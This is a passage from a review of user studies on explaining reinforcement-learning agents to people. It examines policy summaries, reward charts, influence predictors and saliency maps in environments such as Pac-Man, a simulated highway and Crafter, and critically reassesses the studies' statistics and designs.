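When each program was given summaries made to suit it, the imitation program was more accurate on average over 75 runs in Pac-Man and HIV treatment, and the program that inferred rewards was more accurate in the grid world. The table shows accuracies for the individual summaries that Lage and colleagues later gave to people. They selected these summaries because the matched ones did better than the mismatched ones.

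| Domain | Summary made for | Accuracy when imitating | Accuracy when inferring rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | Imitation | 63% | 20% |
| Grid world | Reward inference | 24% | 91% |
| HIV treatment | Imitation | 89% | 44% |
| HIV treatment | Reward inference | 76% | 91% |

Matched summaries predictably did better, since the program chose each one to suit its user. The size of the loss from a mismatch is more informative. In the grid world, the wrong summary reduced accuracy almost to the 20% expected from guessing. In HIV treatment, the imitator's accuracy fell by only 13 percentage points.

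The advantage of matching had two exceptions. In Pac-Man, the program that inferred rewards did about as well with the summary made for imitators as with its own. In HIV treatment, the imitator that received trajectories of four actions predicted few of the agent's actions correctly, yet its reconstructed policy collected a similar amount of reward. A user who fails a prediction test could therefore still have a fair idea of how to get the agent's results.

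*Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019), a shorter paper on the same domains, looked for summaries that work under either model. It found none in the grid world. In the other two domains, some summaries worked better than others under a mismatch. In HIV treatment, for example, trajectories of two or three actions worked better for the imitator than trajectories of four. A designer who doesn't know how users will reason can hedge in some environments but apparently not in all.

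Lage and colleagues think the differences between domains depend on how well each model can represent the policy. In the grid world, the rewards and the map determine everything the agent does, so a program that infers the rewards can reproduce the policy perfectly. The imitator received only the type of each tile and its neighbours, which don't indicate the direction of the 100-point tile if it is four steps away.

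The result therefore also depends on the inputs the researchers gave each program. In Pac-Man, the imitator's inputs included the direction of the nearest food and which moves would hit a wall or a ghost. The agent's policy was to go to the nearest food it could reach without meeting the ghost, so those inputs already contained most of what the imitator needed to copy it. With only the position of each object on the screen, the imitator might have done much worse, so the simulations don't show that Pac-Man itself favours imitation.

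### What people did with the summaries

For the human study, Lage and colleagues recruited 147 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They assigned each person one domain (HIV treatment or the grid world) and one of the two kinds of summary. They left out Pac-Man because people already have expectations about it, and they disguised the names of the disease, the drugs and the measurements. With the summary still on the screen, participants predicted the agent's actions in nine new states, then described in their own words how they had decided.

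In the HIV treatment task, 78% of participants described some form of imitation, such as looking for the example with the most similar blood levels. Only one participant described inferring rewards. Participants shown the summary made for imitators predicted 45% of the actions correctly, compared with 33% for those shown the other summary and 25% expected from guessing. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant.

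In the grid world, 27% of participants described inferring rewards, for instance by deciding that the agent was always heading for a blue square, and 15% described imitation. The other descriptions were too vague to classify. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two summaries (38% and 37%), but participants who described inferring rewards got 66% right, compared with 27% for those who described imitation. Participants were not assigned a way of reasoning, so this gap may have arisen because the more attentive participants were the ones who thought about rewards.

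A matched summary helped in the domain where most people reasoned alike, but the evidence for this is weaker than it appears because Lage and colleagues chose the nine test states to preserve the gap between matched and mismatched summaries. Across all the HIV states outside the summaries, the simulated imitator scored 89% with the matched summary and 76% with the mismatched one, compared with 67% and 33% on the nine test states. This choice widened the gap from 13 points to 33, so the 12-point advantage that people showed could be considerably smaller for an ordinary selection of patients.

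The two HIV summaries also differed in variety. The imitation summary showed twelve separate states, while the other showed four sequences of three consecutive states. A patient's consecutive states may be similar, so the sequences may have covered fewer distinct situations. If so, the imitation summary might have helped people regardless of how they reasoned.

In the grid world, the simulations failed to predict how people would respond. The program that inferred rewards got all nine test states right with the summary made for it, but only two with the summary made for imitators. People who said they inferred rewards did equally well with either. Lage and colleagues point out that people used features the programs did not have. Some thought the agent was trying to reach the centre of the screen, although they had been told that only tile colour mattered. In HIV treatment, some compared the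 overall shape of the bar charts. The use of such features may explain why people were less accurate than programs given matched summaries, and why grid-world participants were more accurate than programs given mismatched ones.

A simulated user shows what an ideal reader with a fixed set of inputs could extract from a summary. If this reader can't recover the policy, that is a reason to doubt the summary, although people may notice something the program cannot. People may also fail where the ideal reader succeeds, so the programs' perfect score in the grid world is weak evidence of what a person will learn in a few minutes.

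Lage and colleagues suggest that people reasoned differently in the two domains because most know less about treating a disease than about finding a way through a grid. They had also expected the HIV dynamics to make reward inference harder. Even a user who knows the agent's goal can't plan its actions without knowing what each drug does to the six measurements, whereas everyone knows where a step in a grid leads. The study can't separate these explanations, and the display also differed, because grid-world participants saw the whole environment at once while HIV participants saw isolated bar charts.

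### Closer models of real users

Real users also make mistakes when they infer rewards. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017) compared examples of a self-driving car's behaviour chosen for different simulated users, one who infers the car's goals exactly and others who infer them approximately. People made significantly better predictions when the examples were chosen using one of the approximate models, but the other approximate models did no better than the exact one. People also predicted better when the examples covered all the car's strategies. They needed to see a clip of the car braking and merging behind another car as well as clips of it cutting in front. This is a reason to check that a summary covers all of an agent's strategies, even when a user model predicts that the rewards are already clear.

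Another approach is to estimate what users believe from their answers to questions. In *PPS*, Qian, Huang and Unhelkar (2024) wrote a program that quizzes users about a robot and infers which of several candidate policies they have in mind. With simulated users, it came close after about three quizzes of four questions each, but those users answered by exactly the process the program assumes. When the researchers told 33 real people what the robot was trying to do and gave them three quizzes, the program identified the policy they had described for 12 people in a rescue task and picked a very similar one for another 7. In a navigation task, it identified the policy for only 2 people and picked a very similar one for another 12.

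Some of these failures may not be due to the program. In the navigation task, participants' answers fitted the description on only about 6 of the 12 questions, compared with 9 in the rescue task, so many participants may never have formed the belief the researchers meant to give them. Qian and colleagues suggest that some people needed more detail than a statement of the robot's goal. In the navigation task, the robot had to turn before it could move in a new direction, and a user who knows which door it is heading for still doesn't know when it will turn.

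Lee and colleagues modelled the learner as someone who infers rewards, and updated the model whenever a participant passed or failed a test. They compared teaching with this model to showing a fixed series of demonstrations in two small grid domains, with 204 participants in the analysis. They measured regret, the reward lost by following the participant's predicted route instead of the best one. Average regret was 43% lower with the updated model than with the fixed series (0.24 versus 0.42). The benefit came mainly from the harder domain, where regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33. In that domain, a robot had to decide whether to fetch a skateboard, and the best choice depended on both the distance to the skateboard and the distance from there to the goal.

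The fixed series included no tests or corrections, so the user model may not account for all of the improvement. A group that received tests and corrections but no further demonstrations had an average regret of 0.29, which did not differ significantly from that of either other group.

Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, found some evidence that people in such domains infer rewards. Narayan collected 363 written explanations from people learning to predict robots in a taxi domain and a skateboard domain. Of 25 learners, 15 mostly wrote about costs and trade-offs, and only 2 mostly referred back to earlier examples. The learners who reasoned about rewards also generally predicted better. This fits what Lage and colleagues saw in their grid world, but Narayan's demonstrations came from a curriculum designed for people who infer rewards, which may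 have encouraged that kind of reasoning. Narayan also gave each learner a single label for both domains, so we can't tell from the labels whether anyone changed their approach between them.

Participants still did better in the taxi domain than in the skateboard domain on the first test. Narayan attributes this to the reward structure, since the benefits and drawbacks in the skateboard domain were more closely balanced. Reasoning about rewards may therefore be common in both domains but help users much more in the taxi domain.

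Some newer proposals have so far relied on simulated users. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein, in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), score an action by dividing its probability under the agent's true reward by its average probability under the rewards the user still considers possible. An action that is 90% likely under the true reward and 30% likely under the user's beliefs scores 3. If it is 90% likely under both, it scores 1, and a demonstration would teach the user little. They illustrated the method in one grid world with three goals and left tests with people for later. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) extends the simulated observer to saliency maps. It selects the map from which an observer who also sees the state and the action could best infer the agent's policy. The simulations predicted people's behaviour poorly in Lage and colleagues'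 grid world, so both methods need tests with people in more than one environment.

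## Experiments that test the same explanations in two environments

The conjectures about behavioural range and meaningful reward components come from an experiment that Septon and colleagues ran twice, once on the simulated highway and once in the Atari game Ms. Pacman. How strongly the experiment supports them depends on what else differed between the two runs.

### Seven agents with known priorities

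The highway had four lanes and 30 other vehicles. Septon and colleagues trained four agents to drive on it, each with its own rewards:

| Agent | Changing lanes | Speeding up | Right-most lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Citizen | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Fast and Furious | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Dazed and Confused | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 15 |

For Pacman, the researchers trained three agents and multiplied the points for each event by different weights. The table shows the resulting points and how they ranked the agents by preference.

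| Agent | Normal pill | Power pill | First ghost | Dying | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal Pill | 1 | 5 | 20 | −10 | Normal pills, power pills, ghosts |
| Power Pill | 0.01 | 5 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Power pills, then the other two equally |
| Blue Ghost | 0.1 | 0.5 | 200 | −0.1 | Ghosts, normal pills, power pills |

The Blue Ghost agent is the hardest to understand from its behaviour. Power pills are its lowest priority, but it has to eat one before it can eat any ghost. A viewer who sees it race towards a power pill could easily think the pill is its goal, rather than a step towards eating ghosts.

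### Clips for some, charts for others

Septon and colleagues recruited 164 people for each environment through Amazon Mechanical Turk and assigned them at random to four groups:

- random clips, the frequency-sampled summary that served as the baseline
- HIGHLIGHTS clips
- random states with reward charts
- HIGHLIGHTS states with reward charts.

Each clip showed the selected state with the ten states before it and the ten after it. The groups with charts saw only a still image of the selected state, because reading a chart takes time. A single random summary could be unusually good or bad by chance, so the researchers prepared ten different ones for the highway and five for Pacman.

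Participants first had to pass a quiz on the environment and the type of explanation. They then ranked each agent's preferences, pair by pair. Each comparison had three possible answers, so someone who guessed would get a third of the comparisons right on average.

The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. This left 127 participants in the highway study and 159 in the Pacman study.

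### Charts helped twice, HIGHLIGHTS once

In both environments, each group with charts ranked the agents' preferences significantly better than each group with clips. In Pacman, the HIGHLIGHTS group did better than the other group with clips (p = 0.002, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of clips had no effect), but on the highway the two groups did not differ significantly.

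The evidence for the charts is weaker on the highway than in Pacman. The p-values for the four comparisons were between 0.014 and 0.018 on the highway, but below 0.001 in Pacman. Septon and colleagues compared every pair of groups, making six comparisons per environment, and they report no correction for this. The simplest correction would divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by six, giving 0.0083, and none of the highway results would meet that threshold. But all four favoured the charts, as did the results in Pacman, so a real benefit is still the most likely explanation.

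The combination of HIGHLIGHTS and charts did no better overall than charts of random states in either environment. But the group that received the combination never saw the agent move, because HIGHLIGHTS only determined which still images appeared above the charts. The experiment tested whether people learn more from charts of decisive states than from charts of ordinary ones. It did not test whether they would learn more from a chart and a clip together.

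Participants' satisfaction ratings followed a different pattern from their accuracy. In Pacman, people with charts understood the agents better than people with HIGHLIGHTS clips, but the two groups were about equally satisfied. Average satisfaction was between 5.34 and 5.39 on a seven-point scale in the three groups that had HIGHLIGHTS, charts or both, and lower with random clips (4.93).

### Two agents with nearly equal preferences

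Septon and colleagues suggest that the combination may help when an agent values two things almost equally. The Fast and Furious agent valued speeding up and changing lanes almost equally. The Blue Ghost agent's Q-values for ghosts and normal pills differed only slightly, which is surprising given that the first ghost is worth 2,000 times as many points as a pill. The table shows the success rates for these two agents, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

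| Group | Fast and Furious | Blue Ghost |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 18% (3–33%) | 12% (0–23%) |
| HIGHLIGHTS clips | 26% (10–42%) | 30% (20–50%) |
| Random states with charts | 44% (34–54%) | 20% (interval unclear) |
| HIGHLIGHTS states with charts | 55% (41–69%) | 31% (17–46%) |

For random states with charts, the paper gives the Blue Ghost interval as 17–46%, the same as in the row below. This is probably a misprint, since 20% is far from the middle of that range.

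For the Fast and Furious agent, the combination had an 11-point advantage over the other group with charts, but their intervals overlap between 41% and 54%, so the difference could easily be chance. The combination's interval barely overlaps with that of HIGHLIGHTS clips (41–42%) and doesn't overlap with that of random clips. For the Blue Ghost agent, the combination did no better than HIGHLIGHTS clips alone, and its interval overlaps even with that of random clips (17–23%). Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, but Septon and colleagues report no significance tests for these two agents, which they singled out from seven.

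Many of these success rates are below the 33% expected from guessing. With the Blue Ghost agent, the better explanations raised the success rate, but no group reached 33%. With Fast and Furious, both groups that saw clips scored below 33%. To go fast, the car has to change lanes to overtake, so people who watched it may have concluded that changing lanes was its top priority.

Charts could mislead people about this agent too. On the highway, Septon and colleagues seem to have based the correct answers on the size of each reward, but the bars show the total the agent expects to collect. If the agent expects to change lanes twice and speed up once, the lane-change bar shows 10 points (ignoring discounting) and the speed bar shows 8. A participant who reads that chart correctly would give the wrong answer, because a single lane change earns only 5 points and speeding up earns 8.

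### Was it the environment?

Septon and colleagues offer two explanations for the modest results of HIGHLIGHTS. One is that the task suited the charts too well. This could explain why the charts beat the clips and why it hardly mattered which states the charts came from. It can't explain why HIGHLIGHTS clips beat random clips only in Pacman, because the groups that saw only clips had no charts and did the same task, ranking preferences, in both environments.

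The researchers' other explanation, that the highway allows too few distinct behaviours, could account for this. HIGHLIGHTS would also add nothing if random clips already showed everything a viewer needed. Both groups that saw clips should do badly if the agents look alike, but well if random clips are enough. Both did badly with the Fast and Furious agent, which favours the researchers' explanation, although this is only one agent out of four.

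Amitai and Amir (2021) warned in *I Don't Think So* that two good agents may act alike in the states HIGHLIGHTS selects, even if they behave differently elsewhere. This could also happen in an environment that allows a wide range of behaviour.

The results may also differ between the two environments because of how the experiment was designed. The highway summaries had eight clips of 21 states each, or 168 states. Since a drive lasted at most 80 steps, a random summary showed the equivalent of two whole drives. In Pacman, the summaries had five clips, or 105 states, which is a small part of a typical game. Random clips were therefore a stronger baseline on the highway, regardless of how the agents behaved there.

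The version of HIGHLIGHTS used on the highway may also have been weaker, because it had a different importance formula and didn't check for similar clips. Without that check, all eight clips could have shown near-collisions. Running HIGHLIGHTS-DIV on the highway would show how much of the difference this accounts for.

The charts differed too. The highway charts had 15 bars per state and covered all five actions, while the Pacman charts had four and covered only the chosen action. The highway charts let people compare the chosen action with the alternatives, but gave them more to read. Both versions helped, but because the charts differed, these results don't show which environment suits reward decomposition better.

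Both environments used still images, so the images don't explain the difference between the environments either. But they complicate the comparison of charts with clips. People with charts saw one state per scene instead of 21 and did better anyway, so charts may help more than the study suggests. Alternatively, some of the improvement may have come from having a still image to study rather than from the chart.

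The two studies also paid their participants differently. Highway participants earned a bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer, while Pacman participants earned 30 cents only for identifying all of an agent's preferences. The researchers excluded 37 of the 164 highway participants but only 5 of the 164 Pacman participants. The highway participants may have been less careful, or the same rules may have removed more of them because that study took a different amount of time.

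Even without these complications, a significant result in Pacman and a non-significant one on the highway would not show that HIGHLIGHTS helps more in Pacman. Suppose it raised scores by 15 percentage points in Pacman and by 8 on the highway. With about 40 people per group in Pacman and 32 on the highway, only the Pacman gain might be statistically significant, even though the 7-point difference between the gains could be due to chance. To claim that the benefit depends on the environment, researchers have to test that difference directly, but Septon and colleagues analysed the two environments separately.

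### Influence predictors

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested another method that separates the sources of an agent's reward in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*. They started from questions such as "Why didn't you go up?" A system could truthfully answer that going up has a lower Q-value, but the user can't act on that. If the system answers that the route passes close to some stairs, the user learns what the agent avoids and could block off the stairs.

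To produce such answers, they train one extra model, an influence predictor, for each source of reward. The predictors learn from the agent's own experience during training but have no effect on what it does. Each one follows a variant of the usual learning rule:

U(s, a) = |r| + γ max U(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward from that source alone, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The formula uses the absolute value of r, so the result measures how much a source matters in a state, whether its rewards are positive or negative.

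Suppose the agent loses 1 point for falling down the stairs and γ is 0.5, the value used in the simpler of the two environments. The influence for the action that leads toward the stairs is 1 when the agent is one step away, 0.5 at two steps and 0.25 at three. If the agent's route stays four steps from the stairs, its average influence is 0.125. If the user's suggested route passes through states that are three, two and three steps away, its average is 0.33. The program compares these averages and fills in a template to produce an explanation such as "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer."

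The influence measures closeness rather than risk. Because the formula takes a maximum, the prediction is for an agent that heads straight for the stairs, which a well-trained agent would almost never do. A user who takes "I fear falling" literally may overestimate how likely the agent is to fall.

Unlike the estimates in reward decomposition, influence predictors are separate from the agent, so a designer can keep whatever learning algorithm works best. However, the predictors may not match the agent. They also have to observe the agent's training, so a designer can't add them to an agent that is already trained. As with COViz, the program needs a simulator to play out the route the agent didn't take.

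### Obstacles in a small grid

Alabdulkarim and colleagues first tested the method in MiniGrid, a simple grid world. The agent, a red triangle, had to reach a green square without stepping on dangerous objects. The reward had two sources, the goal and the danger. In this test, 81 participants predicted which way the agent would go around the obstacles.

In the first of three rounds, the program waited for each participant to predict a route, then chose which coloured shape was dangerous so that the prediction was wrong. The same kind of shape stayed dangerous in the next two rounds, and only those rounds counted. After each round, everyone saw the correct route. One group saw only that route, while the others also received an experiential explanation, a heat map of the agent's value for each position, or the average Q-value along each route.

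| Explanation | Second round | Third round | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiential | 90.5% | 95.2% | 85.7% |
| Heat map | 78.9% | 78.9% | 63.2% |
| Q-values | 81.0% | 81.0% | 66.7% |
| None | 75.0% | 70.0% | 55.0% |

Each group had about 20 people, so the 85.7% is 18 of 21 participants and the 55.0% is 11 of 20. The experiential explanations were significantly better than no explanation, but their advantage over the heat map and the Q-values was not statistically significant.

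Even without an explanation, more than half of the participants got both rounds right, compared with 25% expected from guessing, because they could learn from the correct routes. Adding Q-values helped little. In one example, the averages were 9.84 for going up and 9.66 for going down. These values confirm that the agent preferred to go up, but they don't help predict what it would do in the next grid. The experiential explanation mentioned the "dangerous blue obstacles", and the next grid also contained blue obstacles.

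This also limits what we can learn from the study about influence predictors. The participants needed to know which shape was dangerous, and they learned this from the explanation. A one-line legend such as "Blue squares reduce your score" might have worked just as well. No group received such a legend, so we can't tell whether the comparison of routes added anything.

Participants' comments were consistent with the scores. Alabdulkarim and colleagues judged that 81% of the people with experiential explanations found them useful, compared with 48% for the Q-values and 32% for the heat map. When participants gave reasons for their predictions, 71% of those with experiential explanations used the kind of information the explanation contained. Among those with the heat map, 21% did so, and many relied on the agent's earlier behaviour instead.

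### A diamond hunt with disguised objects

The second environment was Crafter, a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft, in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and avoids enemies. Alabdulkarim and colleagues trained an agent to dig for a diamond, which was worth 50 points. Other achievements were worth between −1 and 1, with penalties for making weapons or killing. Before it could get the diamond, the agent had to complete steps such as collecting wood, building a table and making increasingly good pickaxes.

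The researchers trained 15 influence predictors, ten for helpful achievements, four for unwanted ones and one for the agent's health. Averaging all of them over a whole game would produce a long, vague explanation, so the program used only the action in question and the five steps after it, and reported the strongest influences in that stretch. According to part of one explanation, the agent, called Jade, chose to get wood from a sparse forest, which led her to prioritise building a table, making a stone pickaxe and getting stones. In the dense forest, according to the same explanation, she would have had to worry about her health and dangerous zombies.

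Because people who know Minecraft could predict much of this without help, the researchers replaced the pictures of the game's objects with unrelated ones. One participant interpreted some grey ducks in the new pictures as "evil robot ducks".

Ninety-six people took part, in three equal groups. Each person first predicted which of two options the agent would choose, then saw an explanation (or only the right answer), and then predicted a later decision. The table shows how many predictions were correct.

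| Group | Before the explanation | On the later decision |
|---|---|---|
| Experiential explanation | 40.6% | 71.9% |
| Value of each option | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| No explanation | 37.5% | 34.4% |

The group given experiential explanations showed a large and statistically significant improvement, and the other groups did not improve. Participants also ranked the factors that influenced the agent in order of importance. Their average error score was 1.19 with experiential explanations, 3.09 with the values and 3.63 with no explanation.

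Only 34 of the 96 participants made the right choice at the start, while random guessing would have produced about 48. The disguised pictures probably pushed people towards the wrong option as well as removing their prior knowledge. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether people can learn from an explanation when they can't rely on what they know. The benefit might be much smaller for a user who recognises trees and zombies.

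The explanation also came close to stating the answer, because it listed what the agent would prioritise next and the later question was what the agent would do next or avoid. Many participants combined the explanation with other reasoning, which Alabdulkarim and colleagues take as a sign that it didn't simply give the answer away. More than a quarter of the group also got the later decision wrong, so people had to work out how the list applied.

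People who made good predictions did not always feel that they understood the agent. One participant who answered everything correctly said they didn't know Jade's goal, so her motivation made no sense to them. Another said that the explanations described what she was doing but "not necessarily why". The groups' ratings differed significantly only on whether the explanation had enough detail. Alabdulkarim and colleagues report this difference as a point in favour of their method, but they give averages of 3.33 for their explanations and 4.06 for the values. Those averages would favour the values unless a low number meant strong agreement.

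These comments are relevant to Septon and colleagues' conjecture that reward decomposition depends on components that are meaningful to users. In the disguised game, participants could use the named influences to predict what the agent would do, even though the objects made no sense together. Users may be able to predict an agent's next action without meaningful components, though they may still need them to understand why it pursues a goal.

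### Did the predictors match the agents?

Alabdulkarim and colleagues also checked whether influence predictors represent the agent equally well in both environments. In MiniGrid, they added up the positive influences, subtracted the negative ones and picked the action with the highest total, which matched the agent's choice 72% of the time. Agreement rose to 83% in states where at least one influence was fairly strong, and to above 90% where influences were stronger. The agent had passed through such states more often in training, so the predictors had more examples to learn from.

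In Crafter, the same calculation matched the agent's choice 73% of the time, even though the agent had many more actions to choose from. A program trained to guess the agent's action from the influences scored 61% in Crafter, for all 11 actions, compared with 76% in MiniGrid. On nine test runs, the combined influences differed from the agent's value estimates by only about 3% on average.

An error of 3% can be larger than the difference in value between two actions. In the MiniGrid example with averages of 9.84 and 9.66, the routes differ by less than 2%. A predictor that closely tracks the agent's overall value can therefore still give the wrong reason for a close decision, and users may be especially likely to ask about decisions where the alternative looked just as good.

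### What MiniGrid and Crafter have in common

Experiential explanations beat having no explanation by 31 percentage points in MiniGrid and by 37 in Crafter. These figures don't show that the explanations help more in complex environments, because the MiniGrid figure is based on the share of people who got two predictions right, while the Crafter figure is based on a single prediction. In the third round of MiniGrid alone, the advantage is 25 points.

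The explanation also differed between the environments. In MiniGrid, it compared averages over whole routes, and in Crafter it listed the strongest influences over a few steps. Alabdulkarim and colleagues dropped the competing heat map in Crafter because the agent may visit the same position several times for different purposes. A single value per position would then make no sense. Only the Crafter participants saw disguised objects from a game many of them knew.

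The two studies show that influence predictors can be used to build helpful explanations in two very different environments, if researchers adapt the form of the explanation to each one. The studies can't show whether the adaptation was necessary. To test this, the researchers would have had to give some Crafter participants the averages over whole routes and some MiniGrid participants the short-range version.

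### Studies that change the question as well

Amitai and Amir tested a method called DISAGREEMENTS in the video game Frogger and on a simulated highway. The method shows people where two agents act differently, as Amir and Amir had suggested in 2018. One agent plays while the program checks which action the other would choose in each state. When the choices differ, the program lets the other agent act for a few steps, records what happens, and returns to the state where they differed. It then repeats the process with the roles reversed.

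Some disagreements are trivial, such as whether to overtake on the left or the right. The program therefore ranks them as COViz does, by the difference in value between the states where the two paths end. Agents may measure value on different scales, so the program rescales their estimates to between 0 and 1 and then adds the estimates for each state. For example, if the agents value one end state at 0.9 and 0.8 and the other at 0.3 and 0.4, the totals are 1.7 and 0.7, and the disagreement scores 1.

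In one experiment, participants had to identify the better of two agents, and those with DISAGREEMENTS summaries did significantly better than those with HIGHLIGHTS. The other experiment tested how well the summaries conveyed differences in behaviour, and DISAGREEMENTS did no worse than HIGHLIGHTS. Because the experiments measured different things, their results don't show whether the game made a difference. DISAGREEMENTS also showed both agents on the screen at once, which may have helped regardless of how the program chose the clips.

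The same problem affects *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents*, which also used Frogger and a highway. Its tool lets users search for clips by describing how a scene should start, how it should end and what should happen in between. One study tested whether people without training in logic could write such searches and understand the results. They did well, although many said it took some practice. The other study, with graduate students, tested whether the tool helps people find the cause of a change in an agent's driving. Both studies had encouraging results for the tool, but they measured different things.

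### Smaller steps between environments

Researchers could learn more about the influence of the environment by changing fewer of its features. In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), each participant answered questions about robots on search and rescue missions in two grids, one of 3 by 6 squares and one of 6 by 6. Participants saw charts in one part of the study and animations in another.

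Doubling the number of squares much more than doubles the number of states, since two robots can occupy 18 × 18 = 324 combinations of positions in the small grid (if they may share a square) and 36 × 36 = 1,296 in the large one. The robots' actions and the kind of mission can stay the same. This is close to what a test of environment complexity needs, but the researchers wanted to compare charts with animations, and their hypotheses about these summaries did not concern grid size. They also asked only one question per grid for each format, which would have given them little data on whether charts become more useful as the grid grows.

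Narayan taught the same people about robots in two grid worlds, a taxi domain of 4 by 3 squares and a skateboard domain of 6 by 5. The lessons had the same structure in both, and both used abstract shapes, such as yellow squares for mud, so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew. People scored better in the taxi domain. Differences between participants can't explain this, but the scores show only that the taxi policy was easier to learn. Finding out whether a teaching method is more useful in one domain requires comparing how much it improves scores in each.

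Narayan mainly studied whether people learn more if they also see a robot make mistakes and have to correct them. The results suggest that correcting mistakes, and explaining one's reasoning, helps people remember a policy for longer. Narayan still concludes that no teaching method has proved effective across domains, levels of difficulty and learners.

All these environments are also fairly simple. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have so far applied counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games. Crafter is more complex than most, but its map never changed during the experiment, so a method that helps there could fail for a robot in a busy warehouse.

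## Experiments that compare explanations within one environment

If every participant sees the same agents in the same game, the environment can't explain why one group understands the agents better than another. Three studies of this kind, which used a strategy game, the simulated highway and Ms. Pacman, also tested whether two explanations work better together than either does alone.

### Saliency maps and reward charts in a strategy game

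In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) built their own game because commercial strategy games offer so many actions that each participant might have noticed different ones. At each decision point, the agent must attack an object in one of the map's four quadrants. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when it or its allies take damage. After destroying an object, it moves to a new map but keeps its remaining health.

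The researchers recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. Everyone saw the map, the agent's actions and the score. One group saw only these, one also saw saliency maps, one also saw reward charts, and one also saw both. The charts had six components, such as damage to enemy forts. A program made the saliency maps by changing one property of an object at a time, for example turning a friend into an enemy, and measuring how much the expected reward changed.

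At each of 14 decision points, participants predicted the agent's action before they saw the action and the explanation, so an explanation could only help with later predictions. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored the descriptions against a list of four basic ideas worth 25% each, with small bonuses and deductions for details.

The group with both explanations described the agent significantly better than the group with neither (p = 0.005). Neither explanation alone was significantly better than none. But when Anderson and colleagues compared everyone who had seen charts with everyone who had not, the charts made a significant difference (p = 0.012). The same comparison for the maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

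The main weakness is that Anderson and colleagues don't report a direct comparison between the group with both explanations and the group with charts alone. The study shows that the two explanations together worked better than no explanation, but not that people with charts also needed the maps.

The descriptions suggest that people learned different things from each explanation. Of the 46 participants who wrote that the agent tries to maximise its score, 36 had seen the charts. This is partly because the charts display predicted scores, which participants could simply repeat. Of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen the maps. Half of the groups had maps, so a split at least this favourable to the maps would happen by chance about 15% of the time.

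The clearest difference was that only eight participants noticed a fault in the agent, and all eight had seen its charts. The charts showed large predicted losses from attacking friendly forts, even though the trained agent seemed never to attack one unless it had no other choice. During training, the agent had sometimes acted at random to explore, and its estimates still included the losses from those accidents. The charts were poor forecasts of what the agent would do, but they let these participants find an error in its predictions that its actions would not have revealed.

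### Different needs at different decision points

The explanations did not make people consistently better at predicting the agent, and no group improved over the 14 decisions. Anderson and colleagues therefore analyzed each decision separately.

At four of the decisions, at least 75% of the people without an explanation predicted correctly, so an explanation could not improve predictions much. At others, the agent did something most people found odd. In two cases, it attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and every group did no better than guessing. At one of these decisions, everybody who had only the charts was wrong. Anderson and colleagues suggest that these people needed the maps to see how much weight the agent gave to its own health.

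The charts were more useful when the agent attacked an enemy elsewhere instead of protecting an ally. Many participants expected it to attack the enemy tank, which was weak and threatened its allies. Of the 19 who predicted correctly, 13 had seen the charts. One of them pointed out that destroying a fort earns more points than destroying a tank.

At three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best. At one of these, a participant without an explanation correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the least health, while people with both explanations tried to weigh several factors at once. This pattern could be partly luck, because even if the explanations had no effect, it would appear at about one decision in twelve, and at three or more of the 14 decisions about 10% of the time.

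The timing data are better evidence of overload. Anderson and colleagues added the extra time people spent when given only maps to the extra time others spent when given only charts. People given both took longer than this sum predicted at every decision. This group also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Relating the maps to the charts seems to have taken effort beyond reading each one.

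Anderson and colleagues point out that averaging over all 14 decisions hides these differences. But they identified the patterns after seeing the results, and each group had about 30 people. Researchers would have to predict which explanation suits which decision before running a new experiment. The game was also deliberately simple, so the findings may not hold for full strategy games.

### Choosing the clips or adding maps in Pacman

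The same person, agent and saliency map can produce different results depending on which states the person sees. Huber and colleagues tested this in Ms. Pacman with 133 people, recruited online and split into four groups. Two groups saw clips that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV selected, and two saw clips drawn at random from the agent's play. In each pair, one group's clips had green saliency maps overlaid.

The researchers had trained three agents. One played for the normal score, one earned points only for power pills, and one lost an extra 100 points when a ghost caught it. Participants described each agent's strategy and selected up to three objects that mattered most to it, which tested whether they understood the strategy. They then saw the agents in pairs and chose which one should play on their behalf, which tested whether they could recognise the better player.

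| Clips | Maps | Score for picking objects | Correct choice of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

Without maps, choosing clips with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV significantly improved both people's selection of objects (p = 0.008) and their choice of agent (p = 0.014). With maps, it still greatly improved the selection of objects (p = 0.00003), but the improvement in choosing an agent was no longer significant. People who saw the selected clips were more likely to recognise an agent's goals, such as power pills or blue ghosts. In Amir and Amir's original experiments, people were also better at picking the stronger Pacman agent from HIGHLIGHTS clips than from random ones.

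The maps had no significant benefit on either task. The result closest to significance came from people who saw random clips and chose between agents (p = 0.062). Among people who saw selected clips and described the agents' strategies in their own words, the average score was 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without, but this difference could also have been chance (p = 0.088). Most of it came from people with maps noticing that the agents mainly used information from the area around Pacman. People without maps knew that Pacman was important but did not identify it as the agents' main source of information.

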